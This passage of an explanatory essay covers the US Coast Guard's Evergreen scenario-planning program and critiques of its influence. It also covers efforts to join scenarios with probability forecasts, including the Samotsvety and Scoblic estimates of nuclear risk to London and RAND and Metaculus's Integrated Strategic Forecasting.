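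Long View's best-known success is maritime domain awareness, the idea that agencies should share what they know about activity at sea. A national commission had suggested broad information sharing in 1998, and Long View turned it into a maritime strategy two years before September 11. The Coast Guard fully acted on the idea only after the attacks, when it became a central principle for the service. The Navy adopted it too. The Coast Guard's review found that Long View's strategies would have left the service better prepared if it had acted on them decisively, but also that none of the five scenarios had centered on a long period of terrorism.

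### Scrappy foresight

Scoblic's qualitative study of Evergreen addressed an old management problem. Organizations need to explore new possibilities and exploit what they already do well, but the two compete for money and attention. An agency that answers distress calls every day has little time to plan for the long term. Scoblic found that Evergreen eased this conflict because thinking about the long term helped people act in the present.

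Scoblic's explanation is that the exercises changed how participants thought about time. Ordinary planning projects forward from the present, while scenario planning has people imagine a future and work back to what they should do now. The underwater team fits this pattern, since workshop participants had imagined deepwater drilling spreading in the Arctic, and the Coast Guard began listing the capabilities it would need. Scoblic told Mechanical Dolphin that participants absorbed this view of time without realizing it, and that it changed how they thought about strategy more generally.

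He coined the term "scrappy foresight" for the idea that imagination is a valuable and inexpensive strategic resource. Evergreen needed a small team, some consultants and a few workshops. A single large Coast Guard cutter costs about $670 million, so an exercise that improved even one such purchase slightly could pay for itself. However, the low cost also makes an exercise easier for leaders to ignore, because they have spent little on it.

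In July 2020, during the pandemic, Scoblic presented his approach to managers in *Learning from the Future*, a *Harvard Business Review* article with the same title as his dissertation. The magazine's publisher later included the article in a collection on organizational resilience, according to NTI.

### Whether foresight reached plans and budgets

RAND, Kahn's old employer, reached a much less encouraging conclusion the same year, finding that Coast Guard planning generally had no obvious connection to systematic foresight. The service had no clear guidance on how to link the distant future to near-term plans. None of the documents it used in budgeting had a strong connection to Evergreen's work, and long-term concerns rarely led to specific actions. RAND did not object to scenarios themselves, and its *Developing New Future Scenarios for the U.S. Coast Guard's Evergreen Strategic Foresight*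 offers the program a way to build new ones.

Valentine's *The Coast Guard* (2022), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quotes RAND's finding and goes further. Valentine rated eight Coast Guard strategy documents on fifteen signs of strategic thinking. Each scored between one and three points, while the Marine Corps commandant's planning guidance scored all fifteen. About 65 percent of the tasks in the Coast Guard documents concerned day-to-day operations, compared with 5 percent in the Marine Corps guidance.

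This comparison puts the Coast Guard at a disadvantage. Valentine devised the scoring, applied it alone, and chose the Marine Corps because it was undergoing a radical overhaul. Several of the Coast Guard documents also cover a single subject, such as illegal fishing, so they can't be expected to offer a complete theory of the service's future. But the Coast Guard's overall strategic plan scored only one point, which is harder to excuse.

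Scoblic and RAND can both be right, because they looked for different kinds of influence. He was interested in how people thought and acted, and RAND in whether plans and budgets used Evergreen's results. By 2008 many of the Coast Guard's admirals had attended at least one scenario workshop, and that experience could have changed their decisions even if they never cited Evergreen in a budget request.

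The Arctic illustrates how this might work. Government Executive's *Federal Foresight Community of Interest Turns Five* (2019) credits foresight with the Coast Guard's decision in 2005 to prepare more for Arctic missions, as melting ice opened new sea routes. According to CNAS, congressional auditors found in 2016 that the service couldn't tell whether its Arctic strategy was working because it had no measures of success. Evergreen could have drawn attention to the right problem even though the service lacked the means to follow through.

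The two accounts conflict over how much Evergreen changed. Scoblic concluded that it had led Coast Guard leaders to think about the future more. Valentine found very little evidence of this in the strategies they signed, where some should have appeared if twenty years of exercises had greatly changed their thinking. Evergreen most likely influenced some people but had only a weak effect on the institution. Staff turnover may help explain why. Davenport, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) note in *USCG Project Evergreen V* that active-duty personnel usually change jobs every one to three years, which spreads the habit of long-term thinking but makes it hard for the service to retain what Evergreen taught.

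A single qualitative case can show that an exercise is able to influence decisions and suggest how, but it can't establish how large the effect was. Nobody knows what the Coast Guard would have done without Evergreen, and a program that has lasted two decades is probably more successful than most. Because the service constantly reassigns its people, researchers could test Scoblic's claim by comparing the decisions of commanders who had been through Evergreen with those of similar commanders who hadn't, as long as they allowed for how the service chose participants.

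### Why scenario exercises get ignored

The Coast Guard had noticed the weak link to decisions well before RAND did. Its 2013 account gives three reasons why earlier Evergreen strategies had trouble taking hold:

- They landed as extra work on the desks of people who were already too busy.
- A single strategy often packed in too many ideas for anyone to carry it out.
- No part of the organization was the right place for them, because they cut across several programs but were too general for the technical arguments over the budget.

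The team therefore stopped writing strategies. Instead, it offered a list of future needs and ran short workshops for any unit with a particular decision to make. The gap that RAND found was partly deliberate, because the team didn't want to get too close to the budget. Evergreen was meant to be the part of planning least affected by current pressures.

Companies have similar trouble. In *What Companies that Excel at Strategic Foresight Do Differently*, Backler, Iny and Turner found that only a minority turn uncertainty into an advantage through foresight. They surveyed executives at 500 organizations, according to the BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of the consultancy where they work. Because the companies reported on themselves and BCG sells advice on strategy, the survey is better evidence that the problem is common than that any particular practice solves it.

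The Coast Guard has kept trying to connect Evergreen to its leaders' decisions. RAND's *Paratus Futurum* describes two scenario games held in early 2022 to inform the commandant's strategy, and four more held by August 2023 to explore it. The work also became more specific. In *Preparing the U.S. Coast Guard for an Uncertain Future in Space*, sponsored by the Office of Emerging Policy and Strategic Foresight, Hoch, Stullken and Winston (2025) identified strategies for one new area of activity.

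### A foresight board for the president

In a 2021 report for New America, Scoblic used the Coast Guard case to argue for a national foresight effort. People usually blame short-term thinking in government on incentives such as two-year terms in the House of Representatives. He thought officials also concentrate on the near future because it is easier to predict. If so, telling them to care more about the long term won't help much unless they also have a method for dealing with its uncertainty. He made a similar point about companies in KPMG's *Getting better at seeing ahead*.

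He found growing interest in foresight across federal agencies, but only informal networks connected their programs, which affected policy only occasionally. He therefore proposed a President's Foresight Advisory Board, modeled on independent bodies that report to the Executive Office of the President. Political appointees could lead it, and officials on loan from the agencies would staff it. He thought the president's support would matter more than the board's exact form. Hines, who works on foresight in Houston, welcomed the report as solid research and called Evergreen very successful.

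The National Academy of Public Administration had already recommended a central foresight hub in 2016, and many agencies wanted one, according to First Branch Forecast's *Foresight in the Federal Government* (2020).

The government still had no such office in 2024, when a volunteer group, the Federal Foresight Advocacy Alliance, began campaigning for one, with Scoblic among its advisers. In Compass Magazine's *A Bold Call for the Creation of a U.S. Office*, the group's founders recommended putting the office in the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending plans. That would place foresight much closer to budget decisions than Evergreen had been. They also wanted someone other than a political appointee to run the office, so that it could survive a change of president. Scoblic's board would have been more vulnerable to such a change, since an appointee may get the president's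 attention more easily but will usually leave when the president does.

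## Joining scenarios to probability forecasts, and a test on nuclear war

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, which *Foreign Affairs* published in late 2020, Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed using short-term forecasts to tell which of several imagined futures is on its way. Scenario planners avoid assigning odds because they think the future could unfold in too many ways to do so, while forecasters think careful people can estimate the odds of many political events. Scoblic and Tetlock thought the strengths of each method could make up for the failings of the other.

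### Where each method falls short

Tetlock's part of the argument is based on two large projects. In a study he published in 2005, seasoned political experts had trouble beating random guesses about world events. Events they were completely certain would happen did so 80 percent of the time. The experts who were surest they understood politics did worse than their more curious and self-critical colleagues.

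Tetlock then entered a forecasting tournament run by the research agency of the US intelligence community. His volunteers answered questions such as whether the president of Tunisia would flee into exile within six months. He chose numerate, open-minded people, trained them to avoid common biases and put them in groups. The best of them broke each question into parts, started from a base rate (how often similar things had happened before) and kept adjusting their estimates as news came in. They scored 30 percent better than CIA analysts with access to classified information.

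This skill fades over longer periods, and according to Scoblic and Tetlock, even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away. Tetlock's later evidence in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024) shows that some slow-moving subjects are easier to forecast. If a decision maker had acted whenever proliferation experts gave at least a 30 percent chance of a country taking a step toward nuclear weapons within five years, they would have caught 82 percent of the cases, with a false-positive rate of 4 percent. False alarms could still outnumber correct ones, because most countries never come close to building a bomb.

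Forecasting questions also have to be narrow enough to pass what forecasters call the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could answer them without asking what they mean. "Will a skirmish with the Chinese navy kill at least two Americans by December 31?" passes, but the question policymakers care about, "How much will China threaten American interests in the coming decades?", does not.

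Scenarios can address the bigger question, but a set that runs from China's triumph to its collapse gives a planner little idea what to do. Good stories also seem more likely than they are. For example, people may think a war with China that starts in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause, although the second includes the first.

### From scenarios to question clusters

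The combined procedure begins with ordinary scenario planning. Analysts then work backward from each scenario to near-term events that would suggest the world is heading toward it. They turn these events into a varied cluster of precise questions, and skilled forecasters assign probabilities to them. As the forecasts change and the questions resolve, the analysts revise the scenarios and write new questions.

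Scoblic and Tetlock's main example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050: Triumphant, Ascendant, Stagnant and Imploding. For Triumphant China, they suggested asking whether China would control Itu Aba, a Taiwan-held island in the South China Sea, at the end of 2020. They also suggested asking whether China's economy would grow by more than 10 percent in 2023, and when its global television network would overtake Voice of America among African viewers. If forecasters doubled their estimate of the chance that China would take the island, from 10 to 20 percent, the US Navy would want to know at once, but that change alone shouldn't settle the debate about 2050. If every forecast in the cluster moved the same way, Washington might want to reconsider its strategy.

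Intelligence agencies have long kept lists of warning signs, such as large troop maneuvers. Question clusters improve on these lists because precise wording keeps analysts from deciding afterwards what counts as a large maneuver, and because a rising forecast can give warning before the event happens.

Choosing good questions is harder than the example makes it look. China's economy grew by about 5 percent in 2023, so the answer to the second question was no, but that revealed very little about which scenario was unfolding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner first considers all four scenarios equally likely. She thinks growth above 10 percent has a 10 percent chance under Triumphant China and a 1 percent chance otherwise. A yes would raise the probability of Triumphant China from 25 percent to 77 percent, but a no would lower it only to 23 percent. A question with a lower growth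 threshold would probably have been more informative.

Scoblic warned Mechanical Dolphin that if the questions in a cluster are correlated, analysts may look for the same thing in two places and mistake it for independent confirmation. He also worried about forecasters who are badly calibrated and don't know it.

### The objection from deep uncertainty

The journal *Foresight* reprinted the essay in 2021 with six commentaries. Several commentators stressed the distinction between risk and uncertainty and doubted that the two methods could be combined where uncertainty is deep. Batchelor (2021), in *Scenarios with Probabilities for Financial Forecasting*, also discussed the obstacles to assigning probabilities to uncertain events.

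Tetlock and Scoblic replied to the commentators in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (2021), which treats the dispute as one between people who think in stories and people who think in odds. They argued that each way of thinking has its own strengths, so the best approach uses both. The original essay had already partly answered the commentators, because forecasters in the combined method put odds on checkable near-term events rather than on the whole of 2050.

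That answers only half of the objection. Someone still has to judge how strongly a near-term event favors one future over another, and the invented 10 percent and 1 percent above are such judgments. There is no record of many cases like China's from which to estimate them. The uncertainty Knight described now lies in the link between the forecasts and the scenarios instead of in the forecasts.

Central banks have an easier version of the problem. In *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2026) propose a formula that weights economic scenarios so that together they match a statistical forecast of the whole range of outcomes. This works because economists have decades of data from which to build such a forecast, whereas planners thinking about a war between nuclear powers have no comparable data.

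There is also little evidence that scenarios make forecasts more accurate. In *Can Narrative-Based Scenarios Support Quantitative Judgmental Forecasting?*, Goodwin and Wright argue that scenarios can make forecasts more acceptable by giving a clear rationale for them, but they report finding little research showing that scenarios reduce bias. Goodwin and Fildes were both among the six commentators. In *Scenarios, strategic conversations, and forecasting*, Fildes discusses a study of the Syrian refugee crisis in which participants produced both scenarios and forecasts. The better scenarios didn't come with more accurate forecasts.

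### Two estimates of the danger in London

In 2022, Scoblic himself tried to put odds on an unprecedented event. After Russia invaded Ukraine that February, some people in London wondered whether to leave. To help them decide, Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group with a strong record in public tournaments, pooled estimates from eight forecasters. On March 10 it put a Londoner's risk of dying in a nuclear strike over the next month at 24 in a million. For someone with 50 years left to live, that is an expected loss of about ten hours of life. The group did not recommend evacuating.

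Scoblic published *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast* on March 26, 2022. Josh Rosenberg, who worked with Tetlock's research team, edited it as part of an effort to help experts and forecasters pinpoint their disagreements. Scoblic gave his own numbers with some reluctance and many caveats. He put the total risk of death at about 370 in a million, or nearly a week of expected life lost.

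Both totals come from multiplying four numbers:

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Scoblic's figure relative to Samotsvety's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Russia-NATO nuclear exchange kills at least one person in the next month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.6 times |
| London is hit, given such an exchange | 18% | 65% | 3.6 times |
| An informed resident fails to get out in time | 25% | 70% | 2.8 times |
| Share of people who die if a bomb hits central London | 78% | 78% | the same |
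| Chance of death in the next month | 0.0024% | 0.037% | about 15 times |

Scoblic began his first estimate with the chance of a conventional war, which he thought would almost certainly come before a nuclear exchange. He considered that chance a little easier to estimate because Russia and NATO have a long history of confrontations that stopped short of war. He put the chance of a conventional war with at least 100 troops killed within a year at 5 percent. After informally consulting other experts, he put the chance that such a war would turn nuclear at 25 percent. Multiplying the two gives 1.25 percent a year, or about 0.10 percent a month. Samotsvety's yearly figure was 0.8 percent.

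The extra step resembles the signposts in *A Better Crystal Ball* because it gives people in London something to watch for. Scoblic noted that they might reasonably wait for conventional fighting before leaving.

The two sides also disagreed about the base rate, the risk in an ordinary year. The researcher Luisa Rodríguez had averaged earlier estimates to get a 0.38 percent yearly chance of a US-Russian nuclear exchange. Samotsvety thought this was too high for the period since the Cold War, and cited "new de-escalation methods" and lessons from close calls. Scoblic found that the group's link led to a page about the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963. He thought the collapse of several arms control treaties had made the situation less stable, so he raised the rate to 0.65 percent. But he did not use that figure in his total, which starts from the odds of conventional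 war.

The largest difference concerns escalation. An 18 percent chance of London being hit implies that two sides already firing nuclear weapons at each other would spare the city about four times out of five. Scoblic objected that strategists have argued since the early Cold War about whether anyone could control a nuclear war, with hardly any data. Russian doctrine calls for strikes on political centers, and London is one. He also quoted General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, who said after a 2018 exercise that "it ends the same way every time," with global nuclear war. An exercise for nuclear forces may be designed to end that way, so this is weak evidence. Scoblic thought even odds would be reasonable but chose 65 percent because he was pessimistic.

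### Evacuation, averaging and Knight

Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere replied for Samotsvety in the comments that Scoblic had underestimated their readers' ability to escape, since many planned to leave London at early signs of trouble. Scoblic had taken the question to be whether people could get out after nuclear war had begun on the Continent, when the roads would be jammed. He agreed that people who left earlier would have a better chance, but doubted that many would stay away for months.

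They also objected to Rodríguez's use of the ordinary mean, which a single high estimate can dominate. If one person says 0.01 percent and another says 1 percent, the ordinary mean is about 0.5 percent. The geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, is 0.1 percent. Taking the geometric mean of the odds reduces Rodríguez's estimate from 0.38 percent to 0.13 percent. Scoblic accepted the correction and said it would lower his estimate of the risk a bit.

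These two points don't fully explain the gap between the forecasts, although Yagudin and Sempere concluded that they did. Evacuation explains a factor of 2.8. The base rate wasn't part of Scoblic's total, and even if he had adopted Samotsvety's figure for the first step, his result would have fallen by a factor of only 1.6. The remaining factor of 3.6 comes from the disagreement about whether a nuclear war would reach London.

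Samotsvety and Scoblic drew opposite conclusions on that question. Samotsvety reasoned that a strike on London would probably bring a British strike on Moscow, so both sides would try hard to avoid such an exchange. Scoblic agreed that neither side wanted a nuclear war, but argued that each would have a reason to fire first, because neither would want to lose its weapons before it could launch them.

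They also disagreed about whether the odds can be calculated. Scoblic called nuclear war close to a textbook case of Knightian uncertainty, because no war between nuclear-armed states has gone nuclear. Samotsvety suggested starting from Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the probability of an event that has never happened by adding one to the number of occurrences and two to the number of trials. Sempere had counted 69 years without a Russia-NATO nuclear exchange, which gives 1 in 71, or 1.4 percent a year. He halved this because the rule tends to overestimate. The result was about 0.06 percent a month, very close to the group's forecast.

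Scoblic replied that so little history can't show whether such a model works, and asked whether anyone had tested these methods on other rare events. The rule also treats October 1962 like any other month, and Sempere's halving was itself a judgment. But Scoblic didn't claim that forecasting was useless here, and he wrote that breaking the problem into pieces moves it closer to risk.

He had a similar answer when Samotsvety argued that ignorance doesn't require even odds. The group listed four outcomes: an isolated accident, a war contained in Ukraine, one contained in Europe, and escalation to places like London. Someone who knew nothing would give each a 25 percent chance. But there is no neutral way to write such a list. Scoblic pointed out that it could just as easily include a war contained on one battlefield, in one region, or in Ukraine and its neighbors, and that each addition would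 make London look safer.

### Why events couldn't settle the dispute

Nobody attacked London, but that is almost no evidence of who was right. If the risk stayed constant, Samotsvety's numbers would imply a strike on London about once in 700 years, and Scoblic's about once in 120. After a month without a strike, their Brier scores would differ by less than one millionth. In *Ukraine Post #8*, Zvi Mowshowitz made an estimate between the two and called scoring rules and bets "essentially useless" for this question.

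The forecasters disagreed widely when they had to assume that someone had already used a nuclear weapon. In Samotsvety's October 2022 update, seven of them estimated the chance that London would be hit within a month if nuclear war spread to NATO. Their answers ranged from 0.2 percent to 99.85 percent, with a pooled estimate of 14 percent. One forecaster worried that carefully chosen base rates were less applicable here.

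The same update misreports Scoblic's 5 percent forecast as the chance of a Russia-NATO nuclear exchange within a month, when he gave that figure for a conventional war within a year. The mistake makes his estimate of the monthly risk of a strike on London look nearly fifty times higher than it was.

A superforecaster's record is of limited help with such questions. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), replying to the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and his co-authors, wrote that the program was meant to improve analysts' probability judgments, which required questions that resolve quickly, and never to measure the odds of extreme events. Good calibration on hundreds of ordinary questions is some reason to trust a forecaster's habits, but it can't confirm a figure like 18 percent for something that has never happened.

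The exchange was still useful because it exposed a misunderstanding about evacuation, corrected an average and traced most of the remaining disagreement to a single question about escalation. Two people who had only called the risk "low" and "serious" might never have learned that they disagreed mainly about that question. James Acton, a nuclear scholar whom Scoblic quotes, strongly believes in forecasting but still said of nuclear use, "I can't even estimate the order of magnitude." The 15-fold gap between two careful estimates suggests that his doubt was reasonable.

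### What experts and superforecasters expect by 2045

Two years later, a much larger study, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. Tetlock was a co-author, and Scoblic gave feedback on the questions. The median expert put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045 at 5 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. A sample of the American public put it at 10 percent.

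These figures can't be compared directly with the London forecasts, which covered a single death in one kind of war and a much shorter period. But experts were again several times more worried than forecasters. People who fear nuclear war may be more likely to study it, which would make experts too pessimistic. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the near future, where expecting little change is usually right, and this could make them too calm about rare disasters. The survey doesn't show which effect is stronger.

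Its answers about what would change the risk are more useful to a planner. The median participant thought a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the chance of catastrophe. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk. The median participant thought neither summits between rivals nor another North Korean nuclear test would change the risk. In effect, the survey sorted possible signposts by how much they would change the risk, which is the information needed to build a question cluster.

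Experts also thought six policies together would halve the risk. Superforecasters put the reduction at 42 percent, which is fairly close given that the two groups' estimates of the risk itself differed fivefold. The favorite policy was a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. Experts expected it to cut the risk by 25 percent but gave it only a 15 percent chance of being adopted. Few participants came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, so the survey is less informative about how people in several of the most likely war zones see the risk.

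### Integrated Strategic Forecasting

RAND and Metaculus, the forecasting platform where Scoblic once worked, have turned the general idea into a detailed procedure. Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of Metaculus call it Integrated Strategic Forecasting, and they cite *A Better Crystal Ball*. It has five steps:

1. The team agrees with the people who will use the work on its topic, purpose and time frame.
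2. It builds scenarios, breaks them down into the forces behind them and the early signals of each, and turns the signals into forecasting questions. It keeps the questions whose answers would be most informative.
3. It arranges the questions on a map that links each one to its signal and to the force behind it.
4. As forecasts come in, the team feeds the probabilities and the forecasters' reasons back into the scenarios. A surprising result sends it back to check its assumptions.
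5. It briefs policymakers in time for their regular planning and repeats the process.

The second step makes explicit a choice that Scoblic and Tetlock left mostly to the analysts' judgment. A team that estimated beforehand how much it would learn from each answer might have rejected the question about 10 percent growth in China.

*Introducing Radiant, a networked forecasting tool for strategic decision-makers* describes a tool Metaculus has built that uses AI to help draw the map. The AI suggests questions, looks for connections the user has missed, and supplies forecasts that Metaculus says are nearly as accurate as those of its human community. Metaculus calls Radiant a prototype and says its early users include research funders and Metaculus's own consulting clients.

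AI forecasts could also keep such a map up to date, whereas Alexander points out that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. The hard part is still deciding what each answer implies about the longer-term future, and AI has been worse at conditional questions of this kind.

There is little evidence so far that the method improves decisions. Its developers call it exploratory, and the RAND program that developed it has closed. RAND has kept an archive of the program's 298 scored questions and its forecasters' accuracy, but accurate forecasts do not necessarily lead to better decisions. Good Judgment has marketed a commercial version that joins scenarios to question clusters. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (2026), by Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, recommends forecasting as a supplement to scenario planning and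 other methods that intelligence analysts already use.

Policymakers may also ignore the results. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* cites a study that found that forecasts from the intelligence community's tournament and a similar project had essentially no effect on policy. Integrated Strategic Forecasting tries to avoid this by involving decision makers from the first step. To test whether this works, researchers could give some planning teams scenarios alone and others scenarios with question clusters, then compare how soon each team noticed that its assumptions were failing and how it responded.
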